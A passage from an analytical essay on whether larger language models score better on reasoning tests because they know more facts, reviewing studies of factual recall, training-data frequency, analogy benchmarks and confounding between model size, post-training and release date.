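| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 10 | 90.4% | +0.03 points |
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 30 | 70.5% | +0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | a harder version of MMLU | 25 | 68.9% | +0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 30 | 52.0% | +1.99 points |

The more a test depends on reasoning, the less well size predicts the score, as the knowledge claim implies. But the last column is harder to reconcile with the claim. Among models of the same size, scores on GPQA Diamond were about two points higher for each month later a model was released, while scores on SimpleQA hardly changed. Something other than a growing stock of facts must have raised the science scores, unless newer models store more science and less trivia in the same space, which Li's data can't rule out. The SimpleQA row also covers only ten models, and developers choose which scores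 to publish.

Li also found support for the rule that a mixture-of-experts model's knowledge depends on its total parameters. Among 41 such models, total parameters explained 67% of the variance in recall and active parameters 41%.

### How often a fact has to appear in the text

A model can only learn facts that its training text contains, and it learns common ones more reliably. Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023 that a model's accuracy on a factual question rose with the number of training documents that mentioned the person, place or thing involved. In the BLOOM family of models, accuracy on rare facts also rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size.

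*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Pythia-12B, an open model with public training data, answered more accurately when the name used in the question was more frequent in that data, but that the total number of mentions of the same thing under any name predicted accuracy better. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) also finds a link between frequency and recall in several languages. The link appeared early in pretraining and grew stronger as training went on.

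A fact connects two things, such as a company and its chief executive, and how often both appear together in the training data matters more than how often either appears. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) scores how closely a single linear operation on a model's internal numbers matches the way the model handles a relation. The score correlated at 0.82 with joint appearances, against 0.66 with appearances of the first item and 0.59 with those of the second. Two models with 6 and 7 billion parameters reached a near-perfect score after far fewer joint appearances than a model with 1 billion. This suggests that a larger model needs less repetition to learn the same fact, though the comparison covers only three models.

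Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put size and frequency into one formula. They asked 16 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ran from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked whether each reference existed and had the right details, and another model judged whether it was relevant. The resulting quality score, q, runs from 0 to 1, and the fitted formula is

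log(q / (1 − q)) = 1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19

P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of published works on the topic. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which lets researchers compare changes near 0 or 1 with changes in the middle. For a 70-billion-parameter model and a topic with a million works, the right side is 2.73 + 2.76 − 5.19 = 0.30, which gives a score of 0.57. With a thousand works, the score falls to 0.25. A 7-billion-parameter model gets 0.24 on the topic with a million works, so dividing the model's size by 10 lowers the score about as much as dividing the number of works by 1,000.

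In their references, the larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The median citation count of the genuine papers recalled was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405B version. The smallest models fell back on templates. For example, Qwen3 8B's references included a first author called Smith on all 24 topics.

Size alone explained 42% of the variance across models and topics, and the number of published works on a topic explained another 18%. Smith and colleagues warn that they used published works as a stand-in for the training text, which they couldn't access. They also couldn't vary a topic's frequency while holding everything else fixed, so the formula describes a correlation. Still, larger models recall more facts, including rarer ones, in all of these studies.

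### Models that know the facts and still fail

In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu (2025) asked 15 models each question in two ways to find out how much of a larger model's lead comes from knowledge. In one, the model had to answer immediately, which they treat as a measure of knowledge. In the other, it wrote out its reasoning first, and they treat the change in accuracy as the contribution of reasoning. The table gives MMLU results for five of the models. The last two columns show how often written reasoning turned a wrong answer into a right one and how often it turned a right answer into a wrong one.

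| Model | Answering at once | After written reasoning | Gain | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0.1 | 29.4% | 52.6% |
| Llama 8B | 60.3% | 65.7% | 5.4 | 40.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama 70B | 81.1% | 82.4% | 1.3 | 38.1% | 7.2% |
| Qwen 32B | 79.5% | 81.1% | 1.5 | 33.9% | 6.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 77.7% | 85.6% | 7.9 | 54.6% | 5.5% |

Between the 1-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, accuracy without written reasoning rose by 46 points, while the gain from written reasoning rose by about 1 point. Yang and colleagues conclude that extra parameters improve knowledge more than reasoning. But a model can do some reasoning inside the network without writing anything, so its immediate answers may not depend on recall alone. A model that is already 81% right also has less room to gain from written reasoning.

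The correction rate is a fairer measure because it counts only the answers that were wrong to begin with. It hardly changed between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, but the share of right answers that the model then changed to wrong ones fell from 53% to 7%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more knowledge and so introduces fewer false facts when it reasons. If so, knowledge improves reasoning by preventing mistakes along the way, but they didn't test this explanation. QwQ 32B, a reasoning model the same size as Qwen 32B, did slightly worse when it answered at once but corrected far more of its errors. Its training improved its reasoning without adding to what it could recall.

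Written reasoning helped in some subjects and not others. Averaged over the 15 models, it raised scores by 19 points in mathematics and lowered them by 3 in political science. A model can work out a sum it has never seen, but reasoning cannot supply a date it never learned. Li found a similar limit with obscure facts. Across 30 pairs of otherwise similar models, letting the model reason first raised recall by 2.3 points on average but made no difference on the most obscure questions.

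In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) separate knowledge from reasoning more cleanly by testing models on analogies whose facts the models already know. A typical item is "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to ?". They first asked the model who wrote each book, and left the item out if the model didn't know. They also left it out if the model could produce "George Orwell" without seeing Jane Austen's name, because it could then answer by association without working out the relation. The three models had 7 billion to 14 billion parameters.

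All three still got many of these analogies wrong. Lee's team collected 500 failures from each model and tried to repair some of them. They replaced the opening pair with one from an analogy that the model had solved, such as another author and book, which fixed 32% to 38% of the failures they tried. For the rest, they copied the model's internal state at "Jane Austen" into the position of the word "as", which fixed 26% to 38% of those. In the cases this second repair fixed, the model had the relation, authorship, but didn't apply it to the new book. Together, the two repairs fixed between 50% and 62% of the failures they tried, and neither added any facts.

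This is good evidence that knowing the facts isn't enough for models of this size. It doesn't show whether larger models fail less often because they apply relations better, since all three models were small and Lee's team didn't compare sizes. In *Where Larger Models Excel* (2026), the larger reasoning models in two families did consistently better than the smaller ones on the reasoning benchmarks, and that advantage still needs explaining.

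### Learning facts and learning procedures

Text can also teach a model how to do things. This would be a different way for scale to improve reasoning, but the usual wording, "trained on more text and so knows more", doesn't distinguish it from learning facts.

Early evidence suggested that models relied on memory. Razeghi and colleagues found in 2022 that language models did arithmetic more accurately when the numbers in the question were common in their training text. A model that had learned a general method of multiplication should do equally well whether or not it had often seen the number 24. Frequency can also help a model get the right answer to a comparison for the wrong reason. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts how often the training text of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model mentions each of 215 countries and territories.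 The counts correlate at 0.62 with land area when both are on logarithmic scales. A model could therefore often identify the larger of two countries by naming the one it has read about more. More text would raise its score on such questions without making it any better at comparing areas.

Ruis and colleagues reached a more favourable view in 2024 using influence functions, which estimate how much a particular training document made a given answer more or less likely, without training the model again. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For simple mathematical problems, the most influential documents rarely contained the answer. The same documents influenced many problems of the same type, and they tended to demonstrate a method, for instance in formulas or code, which the team called procedural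 knowledge.

*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applies the same kind of method to the fine-tuning stage. Difficult mathematics problems and easy programming problems helped most, and they helped in both subjects. One would expect this if the examples were teaching general methods. The estimates are approximate because the calculation treats the attention part of the network as fixed.

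Experiments that change the training data give stronger evidence, because they don't depend on such estimates. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes models pretrained on sequences that are generated by simple rules, such as strings of correctly nested brackets, and contain no facts about the world. These models generally did better on algorithmic tasks than models that started from random settings, and on multiplication they also beat a model pretrained on web text. Each kind of sequence helped with different tasks, and some combinations brought no benefit. Bracket matching, for example, requires keeping track of which brackets are still open, and it helped with a task that tests memory.

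Giving a model procedures can also help after training has ended. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) presents Reasoning Memory, a system that collects methods from earlier worked solutions and gives a model the relevant ones while it is answering. Several open reasoning models did better on mathematics, science and coding with this help, and a larger collection of methods helped more. The models had not grown, so in this case added knowledge did improve reasoning. But it was knowledge of how to solve problems, and general web text may add very little of it. This fits the result from Qi and colleagues, whose small model got much better at word problems after training on mostly mathematical text.

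### Proverbs and nonsense syllables

Two analogy studies offer a rough test of the prediction because they sit near opposite ends of the scale from knowledge-heavy to knowledge-free. *ADAGE*, published in July 2026, gives the model a short modern scene and asks which of four proverbs fits best, so guessing scores 25%. In one Japanese item, a mathematics teacher checks the exam papers twice with a scanner before handing them out, and the right answer is "Tap the stone bridge before crossing." Solving it requires understanding the language, knowing or working out what the proverb means, and recognizing the teacher's caution as an example of it.

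The table gives scores for the smallest and largest models in each of the four families.

| Family | Parameters | Arabic | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 24.5% to 70.1% | 24.0% to 41.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 1.7 billion to 32 billion | 44.7% to 67.4% | 29.6% to 30.7% |
| Aya | 8 billion to 35 billion | 44.4% to 54.5% | 25.1% to 25.0% |
| Aya Expanse | 8 billion to 32 billion | 53.5% to 63.3% | 25.4% to 32.7% |

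In Amharic, size made a clear difference only for Gemma. The models' mistakes suggest that most of them were too weak in Amharic for size to matter. When they answered wrongly in Arabic, they chose proverbs with a similar meaning or theme more often than random ones. In Amharic, their wrong answers were spread almost evenly across the three wrong options, as they would be if the models were mostly guessing.

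Better training data sometimes raised scores without an increase in model size. Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B had more targeted multilingual training than the older Aya 8B and scored 9.1 points higher in Arabic with the same number of parameters. *ADAGE* equates this gain with the effect of quadrupling the parameters in the Gemma family, but Gemma gained 20.6 points when it went from 1 billion to 4 billion. The Arabic gain is closer to the 9.8 points that Aya Expanse added when it grew from 8 billion to 32 billion. In Amharic, the newer training added almost nothing at 8 billion parameters.

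The study didn't check whether the models already knew the proverbs. Larger models might do better in Arabic because they know more proverbs, because they read Arabic better, or because they are better at matching a proverb to a scene. The study is also limited because a language model wrote the scenes and the largest model tested had only 35 billion parameters. Automated judges flagged 37.6% of the Amharic test items as doubtful, but excluding them changed the best models' scores by at most 1.3 points.

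In December 2025, Raemaekers and colleagues published a set of nonsense-syllable problems that remove nearly all of this knowledge. Each analogy item gives two relations, such as "A is the same as B" and "B is the same as C", with syllables in place of the letters. The model answers yes or no to whether the relations match, so guessing scores 50%. The table shows the analogy items and four other groups of problems from the same set.

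| Problems | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 47.3% | 55.2% | 83.3% | 83.9% |
| Same and different | 70.6% | 83.2% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Same and opposite | 55.2% | 61.3% | 91.1% | 93.6% |
| Contains and is part of | 92.6% | 98.6% | 86.8% | 98.6% |
| Carrying a meaning across relations | 69.0% | 82.1% | 96.7% | 99.2% |

The two gpt-oss models scored about the same on analogies, 83.27% and 83.85%, a difference of three answers out of 520. The Llama result is less clear because Raemaekers and colleagues give two scores for the 70B model. The 55.31% in their text would put it level with the 405B model, which scored 55.19%, but their table gives 47.31%. The table is probably right, because 55.31% doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 520, and the 70B model scored 48.27% when they repeated the test with the statements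 in random order. If so, the larger Llama did about 8 points better, although both models were close to guessing.

Even that near-chance average is misleading, because it mixes easy items with ones on which the Llama models scored below 25%. In the low-scoring items, A is more than B and B is more than C, and the model must decide whether the two relations are the same. The expected answer is yes, but a model could reasonably answer no, since A might exceed B by five and B exceed C by twenty. Raemaekers and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity, which means a low score need not show poor reasoning.

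On the other problems, the larger models often did better, even though there were no facts to know. The larger Llama led the smaller one by about 13 points on two groups, and gpt-oss-120b led gpt-oss-20b by 12 points on one. This suggests that size doesn't help only by adding facts. But with the statements in random order, gpt-oss-120b lost about five points on most groups and fell behind gpt-oss-20b on several of them. The two Llama models also differ in version and post-training, so size may not explain all of the gap between them.

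Model size seems to matter far more for proverbs than for nonsense analogies, as the knowledge claim predicts, but much of that difference comes from the range of sizes tested. The largest Gemma model is 100 times the size of the smallest, while the models in each pair in the nonsense-syllable study differ by a factor of about six. Over a similar step, from 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, Qwen 3 gained 1.9 points on the Arabic proverbs and Aya Expanse gained 9.8. These gains are no larger than those on several of the nonsense-syllable problems. The widest gap in the nonsense-syllable study is between the reasoning models and the Llama models. On analogies, gpt-oss-20b beat the much larger Llama 3.1 405B by 28 points.

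## Analogy tests on small, large, old and new models

Gpt-oss-20b beat a model about twenty times its size at nonsense analogies, but it was also newer and trained differently. Most published comparisons of analogy scores also use models that differ in both size and age, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The best exception is the GPT-3 family, because OpenAI trained eight sizes of the same design on the same text.

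### Eight sizes of GPT-3

Brown and colleagues gave the GPT-3 models 374 analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The task is to pick which of five pairs of words has the same relation as a given pair, so guessing would score 20%. When its prompt included solved examples, the 175-billion-parameter model scored 65.2%, more than 10 points higher than the 13-billion-parameter model. College applicants averaged 57%.

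With 374 questions, chance can shift a score by about 5 points either way, so a lead of more than 10 points is probably not due to chance. The larger model has 13.5 times as many parameters, or nearly four doublings, so the score rose by roughly 3 points per doubling.

Every model in the series processed the same number of tokens, so the series can't be used to measure the effect of data volume. The refitted loss formula gives an estimate of that effect. At 300 billion tokens, its data term is 0.132 for both models, while its size term falls from 0.146 for the smaller to 0.059 for the larger. By this estimate, limited training text added more to the largest model's loss than its limited size did. More text might have raised its SAT score further, but no model in the series was trained on more.

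The way the researchers asked the questions may also have widened the gap. On average over 42 tests, solved examples in the prompt helped larger models more. On one test, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, adding examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% and raised the largest model's by 10%. Part of the larger models' lead on SAT analogies may therefore come from learning better from the prompt, rather than from knowledge of words or skill at analogy.

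The SAT result fits the claim that larger models score higher because they know more. A solver has to know what all the words mean, and larger models in this family did recall more facts. But larger models may also be better at matching relations between words they already know, which is the main alternative explanation and fits the result too. Separating the two explanations would require a check like the one Lee's team used, which left out every item whose facts the model didn't know.

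### Short stories and long ones

Stories don't depend on rare words, so they are a better test of whether size affects reasoning itself. For *ANALOBENCH*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote 340 short sentences and grouped them by the situation they describe. For example, "You can't pour from an empty cup" belongs with "A fallen tree cannot provide shade". The model reads one sentence and picks the analogous one from four options. The researchers also had GPT-4 expand each sentence into two stories, one of about 10 sentences and one of about 30, and repeated the test with these.

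The table compares the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of three model families. Guessing would score 25%.

| Family | 1 sentence | 10 sentences | 30 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-chat | 40.9% to 55.6% | 26.5% to 39.2% | 23.7% to 29.5% |
| XwinLM | 28.2% to 66.3% | 27.7% to 35.7% | 23.5% to 26.8% |
| Tulu 2 | 55.3% to 71.8% | 25.6% to 51.2% | 23.8% to 31.5% |
| GPT-4 (size unpublished) | 89.1% | 66.5% | 60.7% |
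| People | 96.0% | 72.5% | 73.3% |

Averaged over the three families, the larger model scored 23 points higher than the smaller one on single sentences, 15 points higher on 10-sentence stories and 6 points higher on 30-sentence stories. Tulu 2 was an exception, gaining more on 10-sentence stories than on single sentences. Ye and colleagues conclude that scale brings little benefit on long analogies. But at 30 sentences, the 13-billion-parameter models were all guessing and the 70-billion-parameter ones did barely better, much like most models in *ADAGE* in Amharic. The test was too hard for both sizes, so we can't infer from these scores how a still larger model would do. GPT-4's 60.7% suggests that some combination of size and training helps with long stories.

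That 60.7% is uncertain. Ye and colleagues also scored the models on only the questions that people had answered correctly. People tried 30 of the longest questions and got 22 right. GPT-4 got 5 of those 22 right (22.7%), slightly worse than guessing. A model that solves 60.7% of such questions would do that badly about once in 3,000 tries. The researchers present these results as confirming their trends, but either one of the two figures is wrong or those questions were unusually hard for GPT-4. They did rule out the possibility that GPT-4 had an advantage because it wrote the long stories. On versions written by Anthropic's Claude, GPT-4 scored 69.7% at 10 sentences and 57.6% at 30.

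The table also shows how much post-training matters. All three families start from the same Llama 2 base models, which different developers then trained further. At 13 billion parameters, their scores on single sentences range from 28.2% to 55.3%, a larger gap than either LLaMA2-chat or Tulu 2 gained by going from 13 billion to 70 billion. The 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 scored 50.0%, higher than the 13-billion-parameter models in the other two families. Tulu 2 70B beat GPT-3.5 at every story length, though Ye and colleagues list GPT-3.5 at 175 billion parameters.

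Inani and colleagues used two prompts on their 18 story problems. The plain prompt asked for the better analogy and allowed only the answer "Story A" or "Story B". The other had the model write hints about what to look for in the stories, then read the hints and answer. They ran each problem 100 times, with the right story first in half of the runs. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Plain prompt | With its own hints |
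|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 74.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.4% | 91.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 88.5% |
| People | 84.7% | not tested |

The larger model of each pair scored higher with both prompts. Hints reduced the gap between the two Llama models from 20 points to 17 but increased the gap between the two GPT models from 12 to 14. In the example that Inani and colleagues print, the hints already explain which sailor has the same motive as the teacher, so in the second step the model does little more than copy the answer. The hints therefore mainly let the model reason in writing before answering. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 9 points, still well below the 70-billion-parameter model's score without hints.

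These results suggest that size helps for some reason other than knowing more facts, because each story contains what the solver needs and uses ordinary vocabulary. But there are only 18 problems, so a 20-point gap amounts to fewer than four of them. Running each problem 100 times reduces the randomness in a model's answers but doesn't make up for the small number of problems.

Inani and colleagues also checked whether the same problems were hard for the models and for people. They tested eight combinations of model and prompt, and only GPT-4o-mini with the plain prompt had scores that clearly correlated with people's, at 0.53. Across eight tests, the chance of getting at least one result that strong by luck is nearly one in five. Either way, the larger models scored higher but evidently didn't have a more human pattern of errors.

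### One size, four kinds of training

The four GPT-3 variants that Webb and colleagues tested all come from the 175-billion-parameter base model, so their differences are due to later training. OpenAI built each variant from the previous one, adding training first on code, then on example prompts and responses, and finally on human ratings.

Webb and colleagues think training on code explains why the code model scored well on digit matrices and letter strings but near chance on verbal analogies. Like code, matrices and letter strings are made of simple characters in very regular patterns, and learning to model code may have made the model worse at handling relations between everyday things. The two later variants did well on both kinds of problem, and text-davinci-003 did best overall.

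This result is some evidence against the idea that a model reasons better because it was trained on more text. The code model was trained on everything the base model was, plus a large amount of code, and it got worse at verbal analogies. Additional text can help with one kind of analogy and hurt another, depending on what it contains. However, the comparison doesn't show how much extra text is involved.

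The later variants may also have scored higher because they were easier to test. Webb and colleagues gave the models no solved examples for most tasks, and a base model trained only to continue text may not recognize a puzzle on its own as something to solve. They suggest that training on prompts made the models' existing abilities easier to see. If so, a newer model can score higher without gaining reasoning ability.

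### How much better GPT-4 did on stories

Webb and colleagues attributed GPT-4's improvement on the story problems partly to scale. They tested GPT-4 only on these problems because they had no programming access to it at the time. In near analogies, the characters and setting resemble those of the first story, while in far analogies they differ. For example, if the first story has a hawk who gives feathers to a hunter, the near analogy has an eagle who gives feathers to a sportsman, and the far analogy has a small country that sells computers to a hostile neighbor.

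GPT-4 was almost perfect on the near analogies, but its gain over GPT-3 on the far ones seems to be small. Webb and colleagues report the probability that guessing would produce a far-analogy score at least as different from 50% as each model's, which is 0.39% for GPT-4 and 6.5% for GPT-3. Those probabilities match 27 and 24 right answers out of 36, which would be 18 problems asked twice. If so, GPT-4 scored 75% on far analogies and GPT-3 scored 67%. By the same calculation, GPT-3 got 75% of the near analogies right, so most of GPT-4's improvement was on these easier problems.

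Lewis and Mitchell (2024) repeated the story test with varied presentation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. As Inani and colleagues summarize the results, GPT-4 was right 89% of the time when the analogous story came first and 61% when it came second. That 28-point difference is more than three times GPT-4's apparent lead over GPT-3 on far analogies. The order made no difference to people. Rewording the right story to look less like the original lowered GPT-4's score from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%.

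Inani and colleagues gave newer models the same 18 far analogies that Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3. Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.3%, close to GPT-3's 67%, with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Llama 3.1 70B scored 85.4% with less than half of GPT-3's parameters. Webb and colleagues' prompt also let the model answer that both stories were equally analogous, but that is unlikely to account for the 70B model's 18-point lead. Something other than parameter count improved between 2022 and 2024. It could be the amount or quality of the training text, or the post-training, and the story scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

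### The dispute over scrambled alphabets

Letter-string problems require little knowledge beyond the order of the alphabet, which appears very often in any large body of text. A model might therefore solve them by relying on familiar sequences. Damian Hodel and Jevin West tested this in 2023 by changing the alphabet, and Lewis and Mitchell followed with a larger study.

Lewis and Mitchell reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and listed the new alphabet in each prompt. In one of their alphabets, b and u trade places, so b comes after t. If "a u c d" changes to "a u c e", then "q r s t" should change to "q r s b". Someone who applies the same rule using the ordinary alphabet answers "q r s u".

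Three OpenAI models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and 263 people took the tests. On the simplest problems, people did about as well with changed alphabets as with the ordinary one, while all three models did much worse. On harder problems, which add complications such as a reversed target or extra letters in between, people and models both did badly with either alphabet. In the digit matrices, moving the blank from the bottom right corner to a random cell lowered the models' scores but not people's, and replacing digits with symbols made little difference to either.

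Newer models don't always do better on the same test. On the original letter-string puzzles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did slightly worse than GPT-3. Lewis and Mitchell suggest that this may be because OpenAI fine-tuned the newer models for more than completing text, and the puzzles are text-completion tasks.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They agreed that GPT-4 did much worse with a shuffled alphabet, but attributed this to difficulty with counting. Finding the letter two places after another in an unfamiliar list requires keeping track of positions, which language models do poorly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it reached roughly human scores. Without code, it did about as badly as in the earlier studies.

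The reply shows that a tool can greatly raise a model's score without any change to its size or training. Whether it also supports the claim that GPT-4 can reason by analogy depends on whether counting is part of that reasoning. Webb and colleagues treat counting as a separate skill, like eyesight in a visual puzzle. Their critics think that reasoning by analogy means applying a known relation to unfamiliar material, so a model that needs a program to do this hasn't shown the ability. Lewis and Mitchell also had some evidence against the counting explanation, because the models usually answered correctly when asked directly which letter came before or after another in a changed alphabet.

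### Children, adults and a made-up alphabet

A study with children adds to that evidence and also compares model sizes. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024, published in a journal in 2026), Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues tested 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and several language models. Each attempted five kinds of letter-string problem in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols. The table gives the average share of right answers.

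| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |

Three of the four models matched or beat the children on the Latin alphabet, but all four scored well below them on symbols. Stevenson and colleagues also tested smaller and older versions of these models. Scores generally rose with size, most of all on symbols. The gain on symbols is hard to explain with the knowledge claim, since no model could have already learned the order of an alphabet that the researchers had just made up. But even the largest models still did much worse on symbols than on Latin letters.

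Gemma and the much larger Llama are the only two models in the table with published sizes. Llama outscored Gemma by 19 points in Latin, 35 in Greek and 13 on symbols. In log-odds, the leads were 0.9, 1.5 and 0.8, so the lead on symbols was nearly as large as the one in Latin. Llama's larger lead in Greek may come from knowledge, because a model can learn the order of the Greek letters from text. But the two models come from different companies, so size isn't the only difference between them.

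To find out why the models failed, Stevenson and colleagues asked them to name the letter one or two places before or after another. All of the models did worse at two places than at one, which supports the counting explanation. But Claude 3.5 did this task about equally well in all three alphabets and still fell from 68% to 46% on the analogies, so counting can't be its whole problem. The models also made a mistake that people never made: copying the change literally. If "a b" becomes "a c", they would sometimes turn "g h" into "g c". Gemma did this in 21% of its answers and GPT-4o in 13%.

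### Five models in November 2026

All of these results come from models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones do much better. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) tested five recent models on the scrambled-alphabet problems from Webb and colleagues' reply. They gave each model 600 problems that used neighboring letters and 600 that used letters two places apart. They ran GPT-5.4 at several settings for how much it reasons before answering, and the other four models at their defaults.

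| Model | Developer | Neighboring letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | OpenAI | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | Moonshot AI | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu AI | 58.67% | 29.50% |

In the earlier study, people scored 51.5% on the problems with letters two places apart, so four of the five models scored higher than people did. So the failure that Lewis and Mitchell found is not a general limit of language models. But Long and colleagues didn't test the ordinary alphabet, so their results don't show how much each model's score dropped when the alphabet changed. They also used only one scrambled alphabet, in a set of problems that others had already published.

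The ranking can't be compared with model size because Long and colleagues give no parameter counts, and only Qwen3.8-27B has one in its name. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of GPT-5.4. The test therefore provides no evidence that the top model is the largest.

The results do provide evidence about inference compute, the computation a model spends while answering. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 scored 89.33% on neighboring letters, slightly below Kimi-K3. At its highest setting, with the same parameters and training, it made 5 mistakes in 600 problems instead of 64. More time doesn't guarantee a higher score. GLM-5.3 took 63.8 seconds per problem, over five times as long as GPT-5.4 at its high setting, and had the lowest score. But time is only a rough measure of inference compute because it also depends on the computers each company uses.

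One type of problem also affects the averages. With letters two places apart, Qwen solved 3% of the problems that ask for an out-of-place letter to be replaced, so it must have averaged about 75% on the other five types. Kimi-K3 solved 48% of the same problems. GLM-5.3 solved 7% of them and averaged about 34% on the rest, so its weakness was much broader. A gap between two models' overall scores may come from one missing procedure, which a developer might fix with suitable training, without making the model larger.

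### What word association explains

A solver can also get a verbal analogy right without working out the relation in the first pair. Asked "horse belongs to stable like chicken belongs to ?", young children often say "egg", because they associate the word with "chicken". Adults say "chicken coop", which applies the relation between horse and stable. In many questions, though, the word most strongly associated with the third term is also the right answer, so a solver can ignore the first pair and still answer correctly. Models learn associations from text, so a model trained on more text might score higher for this reason alone.

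In *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?*, Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues (2025) measured how far this goes. They took 872 Dutch analogies from an online learning game that 14,006 children aged 7 to 12 had played, dropped 17 faulty ones, and gave the remaining 855 to eight language models. Each question had five options, all associated with the third word. They then asked the models again with only the third word, and rescored each model without the questions it had answered correctly this way. The table gives the results for seven of the models. Its last column shows how 12-year-olds did on the questions left for that model.

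| Model | Whole question | Third word only | Whole question, remaining items | 12-year-olds, same items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobBERT | 56% | 29% | 51% | 54% |
| XLM-V | 59% | 28% | 51% | 55% |
| Command-R | 57% | 42% | 50% | 53% |
| Aya | 67% | 49% | 54% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 62% | 73% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 58% | 76% | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 60% | 80% | 44% |

GPT-3, the eighth model, scored 55% on the full questions and 31% from the third word alone. It scored 47% on the remaining items, but the published count of those items seems to be copied from GPT-4o's, so the table leaves it out.

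Given only the third word of each analogy, without the first pair, the three strongest models answered about 60% of the questions correctly, twice as many as GPT-3, RobBERT or XLM-V. About 63% of Claude's right answers on the full analogies, and about 35% of RobBERT's, were on questions that the model could also answer from the third word alone. These shares are upper limits on what association explains, because a model may use the relation even when it doesn't need to. Adults scored 57% from the third word alone, so a high score on that version doesn't show that a solver can't reason by analogy.

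Association can't explain the whole lead of the strongest models. On the questions that each model had failed to answer by association, the strongest models still scored 73% to 80%, while the four weaker models in the table scored 50% to 54%. The strongest models' remaining questions also seem to have been harder, since 12-year-olds scored 40% to 44% on them and 49% to 55% on the weaker models' remaining questions. The strongest models must therefore have been better at using the first pair, or at something else that the full question requires. One possible sign of this is that Claude was the only one of the eight models that did no worse when the two pairs came from very different subjects or when a wrong option was strongly associated with the third word.

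The study can't show whether size explains any of this, because Johnson and colleagues don't give the models' parameter counts, and the companies behind the three strongest models don't publish them. Only one comparison involves a clear difference in size, and it slightly favors the smaller model. RobBERT, which has 12 layers and was trained only on Dutch, the language of the questions, scored 56%, while the largest GPT-3, which has 96 layers, scored 55%. However, the researchers had to test RobBERT differently, by comparing the probabilities it gave to each option, and on only 680 of the questions.

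## What else changes between an old small model and a new large one

The near tie between RobBERT and GPT-3 reveals little about size, because the two models differ in so much else. Most comparisons of an old model with a new one have the same problem. A release date doesn't make a model answer better, but developers working in the same year have similar budgets, chips and methods. As these improve, a newer model tends to have more parameters, more and cleaner training text, a more efficient network design (its architecture), more post-training, and more inference compute, because it writes longer answers. Each of these can raise a reasoning score:

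release date → size, training text, architecture, post-training, inference compute → score

Size rises together with the other four factors because all five depend on the date, so in a simple comparison their effects look like part of the effect of size. The date also affects the test itself, because a newer model's training data is more likely to include any test published before its developer finished collecting text.

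If a larger model scores higher because it stores more facts, that knowledge is part of how size affects scores. It is therefore not a confounder, and controlling for it would remove part of the effect under study. Reasoning training is a confounder because a developer can use it or leave it out at any model size.

### The bias in invented numbers

An invented example shows how large the error can get. Suppose that making a model ten times as large adds 5 points to its score on some test, and that reasoning training adds 20 points at any size. Suppose also that the large new models are ten times the size of the small old ones, and that 80% of the new models have had reasoning training but none of the old ones have.

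| Invented group | Share of models of that size | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Small and old, no reasoning training | 100% | 40 |
| Large and new, no reasoning training | 20% | 45 |
| Large and new, with reasoning training | 80% | 65 |

The large models average 0.2 × 45 + 0.8 × 65 = 61, which is 21 points above the small ones. Someone who knew only the sizes and the scores would conclude that tenfold size adds 21 points, more than four times the true effect. In general,

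apparent effect of size = true effect of size + effect of training × difference in the share of models that had it

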